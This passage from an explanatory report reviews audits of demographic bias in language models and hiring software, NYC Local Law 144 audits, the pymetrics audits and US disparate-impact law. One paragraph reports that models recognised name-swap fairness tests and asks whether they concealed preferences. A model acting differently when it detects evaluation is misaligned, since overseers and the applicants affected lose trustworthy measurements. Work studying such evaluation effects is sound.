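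To allow for prompts that share a template, Tamkin and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

y is the log-odds of a "yes", log(p / (1 − p)). The term Xβ contains the effects of age, gender and race across all decisions, Zu contains each decision's departure from those overall effects, and ε is what remains. The coefficients β compare each group with a 60-year-old white man. A coefficient of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. The effect on actual decisions may be smaller still, because a system that acts on the more likely answer makes the same decision at 55% as at 73%.

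Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The race effects were much smaller when a name implied the person's race than when the prompt stated it, and for Black people the effect of names was not statistically significant. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

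In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied ordinary chats instead of decisions. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so they replayed real conversations under different names, using only the first message because the user's later messages depended on the first reply. A second model then judged whether each pair of responses reinforced a harmful stereotype.

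Random variation can look like a stereotype, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse cases. If 3% of response pairs suggested nursing to Mary and medicine to John, and 2.9% did the opposite, the net rate would be 0.1%. Across random English prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all six models. It was highest for open-ended requests. When users asked for a story, the rate exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Reinforcement learning after initial training made the biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

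The judge's ratings matched those of human raters closely for gender but less closely for race, so the finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer is less certain. The study also covers only bias towards the user, such as a person writing a CV with ChatGPT. A job applicant screened by a model faces different risks.

### Realistic detail brings gaps back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with altered names and told them not to discriminate. With little other context, racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The instructions were less effective when the prompt included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

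These additions produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points. The gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included a description of Meta. Asking for written reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also required the top 10%.

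Every gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted those passages. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

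In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had also found a pattern in several open models' internal activity that distinguished Black from white people in unrelated texts. Neutralising it greatly reduced the college effect, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not only to the other things a college signals. The same intervention kept the other gaps below 2.5 points.

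### The audits of 2026

Gao and colleagues copied the design of the large field experiment and asked 14 models for a yes or no on 24,024 pairs of applications to real US job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively white or Black. Four pairs shared each posting, so the researchers resampled whole postings to calculate confidence intervals. The table shows some of the gaps in callback rates, including those from a separate comparison of men and women.

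| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points towards white names | 1.92 points towards men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 points towards women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points towards Black names | 2.12 points towards women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points towards Black names | 0.18 points towards women, not significant after correction |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 points towards Black names, not significant after correction | None detected |
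| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. The largest gap in the other direction, 3.01 points, came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo was their only model from 2023. Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured women and most non-white groups in Tamkin and colleagues' test. The evidence that newer models do not favour white names is much stronger than the evidence that older models generally did.

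Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 applications in each field with 40 names and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The callback rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white names, on a base of 56%, giving an impact ratio above 0.99.

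A null result could also mean that the test was too weak. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They measured 0.48 when they had planted 0.50 and 0.19 when they had planted 0.25, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. For hiring, they could rule out gaps as large as those in an earlier study of charitable aid.

Two audits from November 2026 found little evidence of demographic bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no name bias, including for Indian surnames associated with caste. Young and Matthews asked 17 models, some in several configurations, to assess patients in pain. None of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the first of their two studies could not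 rule out differences of about 20 points in opioid decisions. Decisions varied far more with the model and its settings than with the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

### Why studies disagree

Results differ partly because audits test different models, but they also differ for the same model when the auditor changes how it is asked to judge candidates. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on interests and community activities. When the models had to pick a winner, candidates from minority backgrounds had a selection ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time and the disparity disappeared.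 When the models scored résumés one at a time, the groups' scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious because the models mostly picked whichever candidate came first and preferred résumés with a fuller final section. They are right about what caused the ratio, but an employer who makes a model rank applicants without ties would force the same choices, and the tie-breaks would then decide who got an interview. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, and they acknowledge that their result may not hold for forced rankings.

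The order in which options are presented affects a model's choices even when ties are possible. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the difference could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues also found that the order of two résumés significantly altered which one the model chose. An auditor can cancel out the effect of order by showing every group equally often in every position.

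The result of a counterfactual test also depends on how the auditor signals identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. The prompts signalled race through a name, African American dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and the study measured how each signal changed the answer to each prompt. These changes had an average correlation of 0.66 between different kinds of signal for the same race, compared with 0.98 between Black and white users with the same kind of signal. The changes therefore depended more on the kind of signal than on the race signalled. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals made the answers more favourable to Black users and others made them less favourable.

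Selectivity may explain some of the remaining differences. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every candidate, so they could not show a gap. When only the top 10% are admitted, more candidates can fall close to the cutoff, where a slight preference is enough to change the decision. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Gao and colleagues described each job only by firm, title, location and date, so neither audit repeated the conditions in which Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps.

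Mistakes in a test's design can also create a gap. In a side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran at first found that rewording the instructions lowered the ratings of Black names by 0.32 relative to white ones, but their schedule had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

### What a name can and cannot stand for

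A name that signals race also suggests social class, age, religion or foreign origin. If a model gives a lower score to an applicant called Lakisha, it may be responding to an assumption about income rather than to race. The applicant is disadvantaged either way, but an auditor cannot conclude that every Black applicant would be.

Using more names, the usual reply, does reduce the influence of individual names' quirks. Removing any one of Vohra and Ravikiran's 40 names changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations, and Tonneau and colleagues got almost identical results from three lists with little overlap. But if most names on the "Black" list suggest a lower income than those on the "white" list, adding similar names won't separate the effect of race from that of class. To do that, the auditor would have to match the names on perceived class or vary class separately.

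Names can also be too weak a signal. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, Black and white names changed the models' answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. This could mean that the models treat the groups alike, or that a first name alone barely signals race to them. A model that passes a name test may still react to dialect or to a list of activities. Removing names from résumés does not remove these other signals. In Chen and Xiao's study, models identified the intended background from the remaining text 76% of the time.

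### From test prompts to real use

Small changes in wording can alter a result, and an auditor can only find out whether they do by trying several versions. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of answers differed between a female and a male name, but the difference disappeared when "some" replaced "5". In Karvonen and Marks's study, the gap varied with the exact instruction against discrimination and reached 15 points in one combination. But Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from two rewordings of their hiring prompts after they corrected the mistake in their design.

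Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names and later asked about the purpose. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave every copy the same rank, but they also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. With a single application, no model mentioned a test without being asked, so recognition is less likely to explain the null results for ratings and yes-or-no decisions.

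The best answer to both problems is to use real prompts, as OpenAI did with its chats and as LangFair is designed to do. An employer can do the same by swapping names in applications it has received and using its own instructions and job descriptions. Outside auditors rarely have these materials, so they have to guess at the wording a company uses.

Even a perfect result on real prompts shows only how the model responds to the signal the auditor changed. A model that ignores names can still select groups at very different rates, like the lender that used only postcodes. A name test also doesn't measure who applied or what recruiters do with the score. Recruiters may follow it, overrule it or never look below the top ten, and auditors can find out which only from records of real applicants.

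## What published hiring audits have shown and missed

Employers rarely publish records of how their screening software treats real applicants, but New York City requires some to publish selection figures by race and sex. The company pymetrics, which screened applicants with online games, also let outside researchers examine its code and later the results of 4.2 million applications.

### What New York City requires

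Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in New York City unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

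The law covers software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the city's rules limit this to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
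- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

An employer that gives the software's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight could conclude that the law does not apply, even if the score determines the outcome of many applications.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the required figures depend on the kind of tool. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it only gives scores, the auditor reports each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample. In both cases, the auditor also reports each group's impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, the federal racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group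 that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The median is a convenient cutoff, but few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower than group A's. About 550 people in group A and 450 in group B score above the median, so the published audit would show an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 200, about 122 of them come from group A and 78 from group B, and the ratio is 0.64.

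Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the employer may be breaking other anti-discrimination laws, which a different city agency enforces. The law's penalties, up to $1,500 per violation per day according to DLA Piper, are for failing to carry out the audit, publish it or notify candidates.

### What 116 audits contained

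Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no public list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and job as one audit. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one.

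In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Two sexes and seven racial categories make 14 combined groups, some of them tiny, and the lowest of many ratios will often be low by chance. The 53% therefore does not mean that half of the tools are biased. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues (2024), which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, sounds more reassuring but is compatible with theirs. Across 13 audit reports, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, which leaves at most about 15 low ratios, or roughly one per report.

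Auditors also disagreed about how to calculate the impact ratio. The law defines it as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. One auditor apparently ignored groups below 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group. Suppose the selection rates are 60% for a very small group, 50% for white applicants and 45% for Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 if the auditor divides by the small group's rate and 0.90 if the auditor uses the white rate. The first method follows the law's definition, but the second may be more informative because a rate based on a handful of people is unstable.

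The meaning of "selected" can vary between tools. Two HackerRank tools, one of which detects plagiarism, select people for an outcome they would rather avoid, so a high selection rate is bad for the group. Gerchick and colleagues therefore left these tools out of their analysis of impact ratios.

### Other employers' applicants and invented ones

An employer's audit often does not describe that employer's own applicants, because the law lets an auditor pool records from every employer that uses the same tool, across different jobs. An employer can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had separately posted reports with identical results on tools from HireVue, a large vendor of hiring software. They think these reports probably drew on the same analyses, though they could not confirm it.

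Pooling data across employers can help because a small employer may have too few applicants to produce stable rates. But employers set different thresholds for the same score and attract different applicants, so a pooled ratio may not describe any of them. The audits also seldom gave enough detail for a reader to judge whether it did. The team could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%.

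When there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the law allows "test data" instead. About 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python, so the scores had no connection to how the tool treats anyone. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Some companies nevertheless made strong claims about their results. One vendor said its audit ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit apparently did not report how many applicants were in each group. An auditor said that tools had "passed", including some for which it had no demographic data on the vast majority of applicants.

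### What missing race and sex can hide

In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law requires the audit to state how many people had missing data but leaves them out of the rates. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could affect the results.

Suppose an employer knows of 100 applicants from a group and selected 40 of them. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 belonged to the group and the employer rejected them all, the group's true selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%. If all 50 belonged to it and the employer selected them all, the rate would be 90 out of 150, or 60%. In general, with x people of unknown group:

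selected / (known members + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (known members + x)

If the most selected group's rate is 50%, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. With that 50% held fixed, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. A ratio above 1 would make the group with the reported 40% rate the most selected.

The range depends on what the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 people:

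| What the auditor assumes or knows | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 may belong to the group | 27% to 60% | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| The group makes up 20% of the 50, as it does of the applicants whose race is known | 36% to 45% | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Any of the 50 may belong to the group, but the employer selected exactly 20 of them | 31% to 50% | 0.62 to 1.00 |

70% of the published impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8 under the assumption in the first row. The share falls to 28% under the assumption in the second row, that people of unknown race or sex have the same make-up as everyone else. Both figures include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

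Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule. The 70% comes from applying the worst case to each group in turn, but the same 50 people cannot all be Black and all be Asian. The 28% still assumes that the employer rejected every unidentified member of the group. Gerchick and colleagues preferred the assumption behind the 70% because it was the least restrictive, and because earlier research, as they read it, suggested that people who withhold their race are unlikely to resemble those who give it. The safest conclusion is that a published ratio of 0.85 or 0.9 cannot rule out a violation if it leaves out many applicants.

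The third row uses the number of unidentified applicants selected, which employers know but need not publish. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require them to publish it. In the example, knowing that the employer selected 20 of the 50 unidentified applicants narrows the range from 33 percentage points to 19, without any of them having to disclose their race.

### How the city enforced the law

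Because of how the law defines a covered tool, employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. If an employer has posted no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has concluded that its software isn't covered. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this problem. It makes the small number of published audits weak evidence of either widespread violation or compliance.

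An enforcement agency could find out by asking employers how they use their tools. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. Timko and Schmidt (2026) describe the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law.

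The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Even if the hotline worked, many violations would go unreported, because applicants who never received a notice may not know that software was involved.

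The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and where the employer had posted the results. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

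In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It is hard to see how the department could know that non-compliance is rare without taking either step.

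WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner early in the year. The department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The alert advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech described in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI-related harms. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

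More investigators could fix the problems with complaints and reviews, but Local Law 144 would still not require an employer to change a tool because of a low impact ratio.

### How pymetrics trained its models to pass

pymetrics went further than the New York law and made the four-fifths rule a condition of using a model. Applicants played about a dozen short online games meant to measure traits such as attention, planning and willingness to take risks. The software turned each person's play into 64 numerical features. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company then built a model for each client:

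1. The client chose 50 to 100 employees who did the job well, and they played the games.
2. pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players, chosen to resemble likely applicants.
3. A standard machine-learning method learned to tell the two groups apart, so that applicants who played like the successful employees would score highly.
4. pymetrics ran the model on a separate "bias group", typically of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group.
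5. It calculated each group's impact ratio at two cutoffs: the top half of scores and the top 30%.
6. If a ratio was below 0.8, the software tried other combinations of features and trained the model again. pymetrics deployed the most accurate model that passed.

If no model passed, pymetrics could ask the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or give up on the model. The method used race and sex only to decide which combinations of features were acceptable, never as inputs.

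Raghavan and Kim worried about this practice because it uses the metric as a target. A model that passes because of a lucky combination of features may fail when tested on different people.

### What the 2021 code audit checked

Wilson and colleagues, from Northeastern University, examined pymetrics' code in the summer of 2020. The company paid for the work through a grant to the university, and half of the paper's eight authors were its employees. To protect their independence, the auditors published the contract, collected the money before delivering their findings, and kept their tests secret from the company. The contract let them publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. According to the paper, pymetrics did not materially change the methods or results.

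The auditors received a blank copy of the program that staff used to build models, seven completed copies from real clients, and the full data for one of those clients. They reached five main findings:

- The code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly.
- Race and sex were not inputs to the models, and neither were obvious proxies such as postcodes.
- The auditors could not get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated data about a client's employees.
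- An employee of pymetrics could technically release a model without testing it, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee made this unlikely.
- The method of filling in missing game results did not noticeably affect whether the model passed, even though some groups had more missing results than others.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed on these points, and they were open about what they had left out. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also did not investigate whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, or check the company's annual tests of models already in use, which mattered most for applicants.

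The code tested each model on the bias group, which differed from the people who would apply for a particular job. Suppose a model scores people higher for quick reactions, and Black and white players in the database are equally quick. If the Black applicants for one job happen to be older than the white applicants, and so slower on average, the model may still recommend a smaller share of them. Wilson and colleagues raised this concern but could not resolve it. They relied partly on the company's assurance that it tested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

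### Testing each job separately

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of real job applicants for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers treated each model result as either "recommend" or "do not recommend". On average, the models did not recommend about 42% of applications. The researchers assumed that employers would very probably reject those not recommended, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

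With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, the group with the lowest rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and found no gap large enough to cause concern. Bommasani and colleagues objected that US hiring guidelines call for job-by-job analysis and that pooling can conceal gaps.

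An invented example with two jobs shows how:

| | Group A: recommended | Group B: recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Sales | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Pooling can also hide a large gap in one job when no other job offsets it. If a tool recommends 55% of both groups for nine jobs, and 55% of group A and 25% of group B for a tenth job of the same size, the pooled rates are 55% and 52%.

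Bommasani and colleagues tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it broke the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant in a z-test, and then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
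|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian applicants | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic applicants | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White applicants | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Of the 1,746 positions, 772 were tested, and 82 of those (10.62%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These 82 positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and almost 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Very few positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so in these data pooling mainly diluted the large gaps among many small ones. Adverse impact by gender was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

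The comparison with Hispanic applicants makes it unlikely that chance explains the result. The data contain slightly fewer Hispanic than Black applicants, so the rates for Hispanic applicants should be at least as noisy, but only 6 positions showed adverse impact on them.

If the models had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward, or 29% of those Black applicants submitted for these positions. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Chance has probably inflated both numbers somewhat, because the researchers calculated them only for positions that had large gaps.

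Even within groups of similar jobs, summary ratios could hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the summary impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but about 17% of the individual positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only field where the summary ratio also failed.

These results are consistent with the code audit, because Wilson and colleagues checked that each model passed on the bias group before anyone used it, while Bommasani and colleagues checked what happened with actual applicants. pymetrics may have replaced some of the models after its own tests. But an employer that had read only the 2021 audit could easily have believed that its model met the four-fifths rule for its own applicants, and for dozens of positions that was false.

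The finding also shows a weakness in the New York law. The city's guidance allows an auditor to merge data from many employers, and its worked example appears not to account for differences between positions. An auditor who pooled the pymetrics data this way would have reported ratios above 0.8 for all four racial groups.

### Rejected by every employer

An audit of one tool at one employer cannot show what happens to a person who applies to several employers that use the same vendor. The vendor pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would get the same score at any other company that used it.

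Few people applied to two companies that used the same model. More often, different models judged the same game results. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 21 people, received none.

Some applicants would be rejected everywhere even if the decisions were unrelated. If four models each independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% would be rejected by all four (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42). Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation using the actual rejection rate of each position a person applied to. They found that, whatever the number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than expected if the decisions were independent.

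Bommasani and colleagues then made the same calculation for Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment with fictitious applications, and found that the share of applicants whom every company ignored matched the prediction for independent decisions. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing to each employer. Real applicants differ in ability, so independent human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability apart from the games, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection. The missing measure does not affect their findings on adverse impact, which require only the recommendations and the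 applicants' race.

A simulation provides some evidence that the rejected applicants were not unsuitable for every job. pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained usable results for 939 of them. Each of the 939 received a recommendation from at least 52 models, or 11%. Bommasani and colleagues then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced. A person would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In reality, 84% of the applicants applied to only one position that used pymetrics.

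A fairness toolkit would not detect that every model rejects some of the same people, because it compares groups and those people may come from all of them. Finding them requires records that track the same person across employers, which usually only the vendor has.

### How far the pymetrics results extend

The data end in 2022 and come from one vendor that used games to assess applicants. They do not show how the language models that now read résumés treat applicants, or how common repeated rejection is among employers that use them. The researchers also did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. Adverse impact at a position does not prove that the employer broke the law, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well.

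About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, although pymetrics had told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The difference may be because some employers did not allow pymetrics to ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data led them to underestimate the problem, because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and could not test positions where too few applicants had reported their race. They are right about the number of people affected, but the impact ratio at a particular position could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to answer, as in the New York audits.

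### What publication and access made possible

Researchers could find these weaknesses because New York required employers to publish audit results and pymetrics opened its records. Gerchick and colleagues needed the published ratios and counts to calculate their bounds and to notice that several companies had posted the same results. Their public tracker and dataset let other researchers repeat the work. The city also benefited from this kind of search, because it took the 32 companies whose audits it reviewed from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, where some of Gerchick's team work.

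The pymetrics study depended even more on access. The company's agreement with the researchers let it remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings. The researchers could measure repeated rejection and adverse impact by position only because the company had also collected applicants' race and kept an identifier for each person.

The company that shared its data is now the one with documented adverse impact, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their paper will discourage companies from sharing data or recording race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive for published audits, permanent copies of old reports, and results at the cutoffs employers actually use. These changes, along with separate results for each position, would let an applicant or regulator check the results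 for a specific job instead of an average across many jobs.

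## What discrimination law asks beyond a ratio

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an applicant can challenge a neutral hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The court asks what caused the gap between the groups, whether the employer can justify the practice, and whether a fairer one would have worked just as well. A toolkit's ratio measures the gap, which helps with only part of the first question.

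### From Griggs to the three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court first interpreted it to cover disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971. The electricity company Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or to have passed a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it held that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives.

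In 1989, the Court made such claims harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Court held that the workers also had to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance and persuade the court that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed the second requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the statute. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the resulting three steps, though this memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues for a much narrower doctrine.

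| Step | Who has to prove it | What they have to prove | What a toolkit can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disparity | Applicant | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The size of the gap |
| 2. Justification | Employer | The practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity | Accuracy, if the label records job performance |
| 3. Alternative | Applicant | The employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact | The gaps and accuracy of other models, once someone has built them |

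Even at the first step, a ratio doesn't identify what caused a disparity. Suppose an employer rejects everyone without a degree and then uses a model to shortlist applicants from those who remain. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 and 400 have degrees. The model shortlists half of the degree holders in each group, 300 from A and 200 from B. The impact ratio is 0.67 for the whole process but 1 for the model alone. An auditor who gave a toolkit only the final shortlist could blame the model for a gap that the degree requirement created. If the parts of a process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute allows the applicant to challenge them as one practice.

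At the second step, the employer has to connect the practice to the job, for example by showing that scores predict how well people work. High accuracy in a toolkit's report would be a weak defence if the label recorded only recruiters' opinions of applicants, as in the earlier hiring example. The 2021 code audit of pymetrics did not examine whether scores predicted job performance.

### How a rule of thumb became a metric

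Advisers to California's fair employment commission drew up the 80% test in 1971, and the federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines. Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact". The word "generally" allows for exceptions. Even if a procedure has an adverse impact, an employer can keep it by validating it, which means gathering evidence that it is job-related.

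Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into something else. In a widely used definition from the fairness literature, a dataset "has disparate impact" if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the majority's is 0.8 or less. Anyone who adopts this definition has made several changes to the rule:

- The agencies and the employment setting have disappeared, so the definition seems to apply to any decision.
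- Two groups have replaced the separate racial and ethnic groups in the guidelines.
- The comparison group is now the majority, where the guidelines use whichever group has the highest rate.
- The people in the dataset have become the relevant population, whoever they happen to be.

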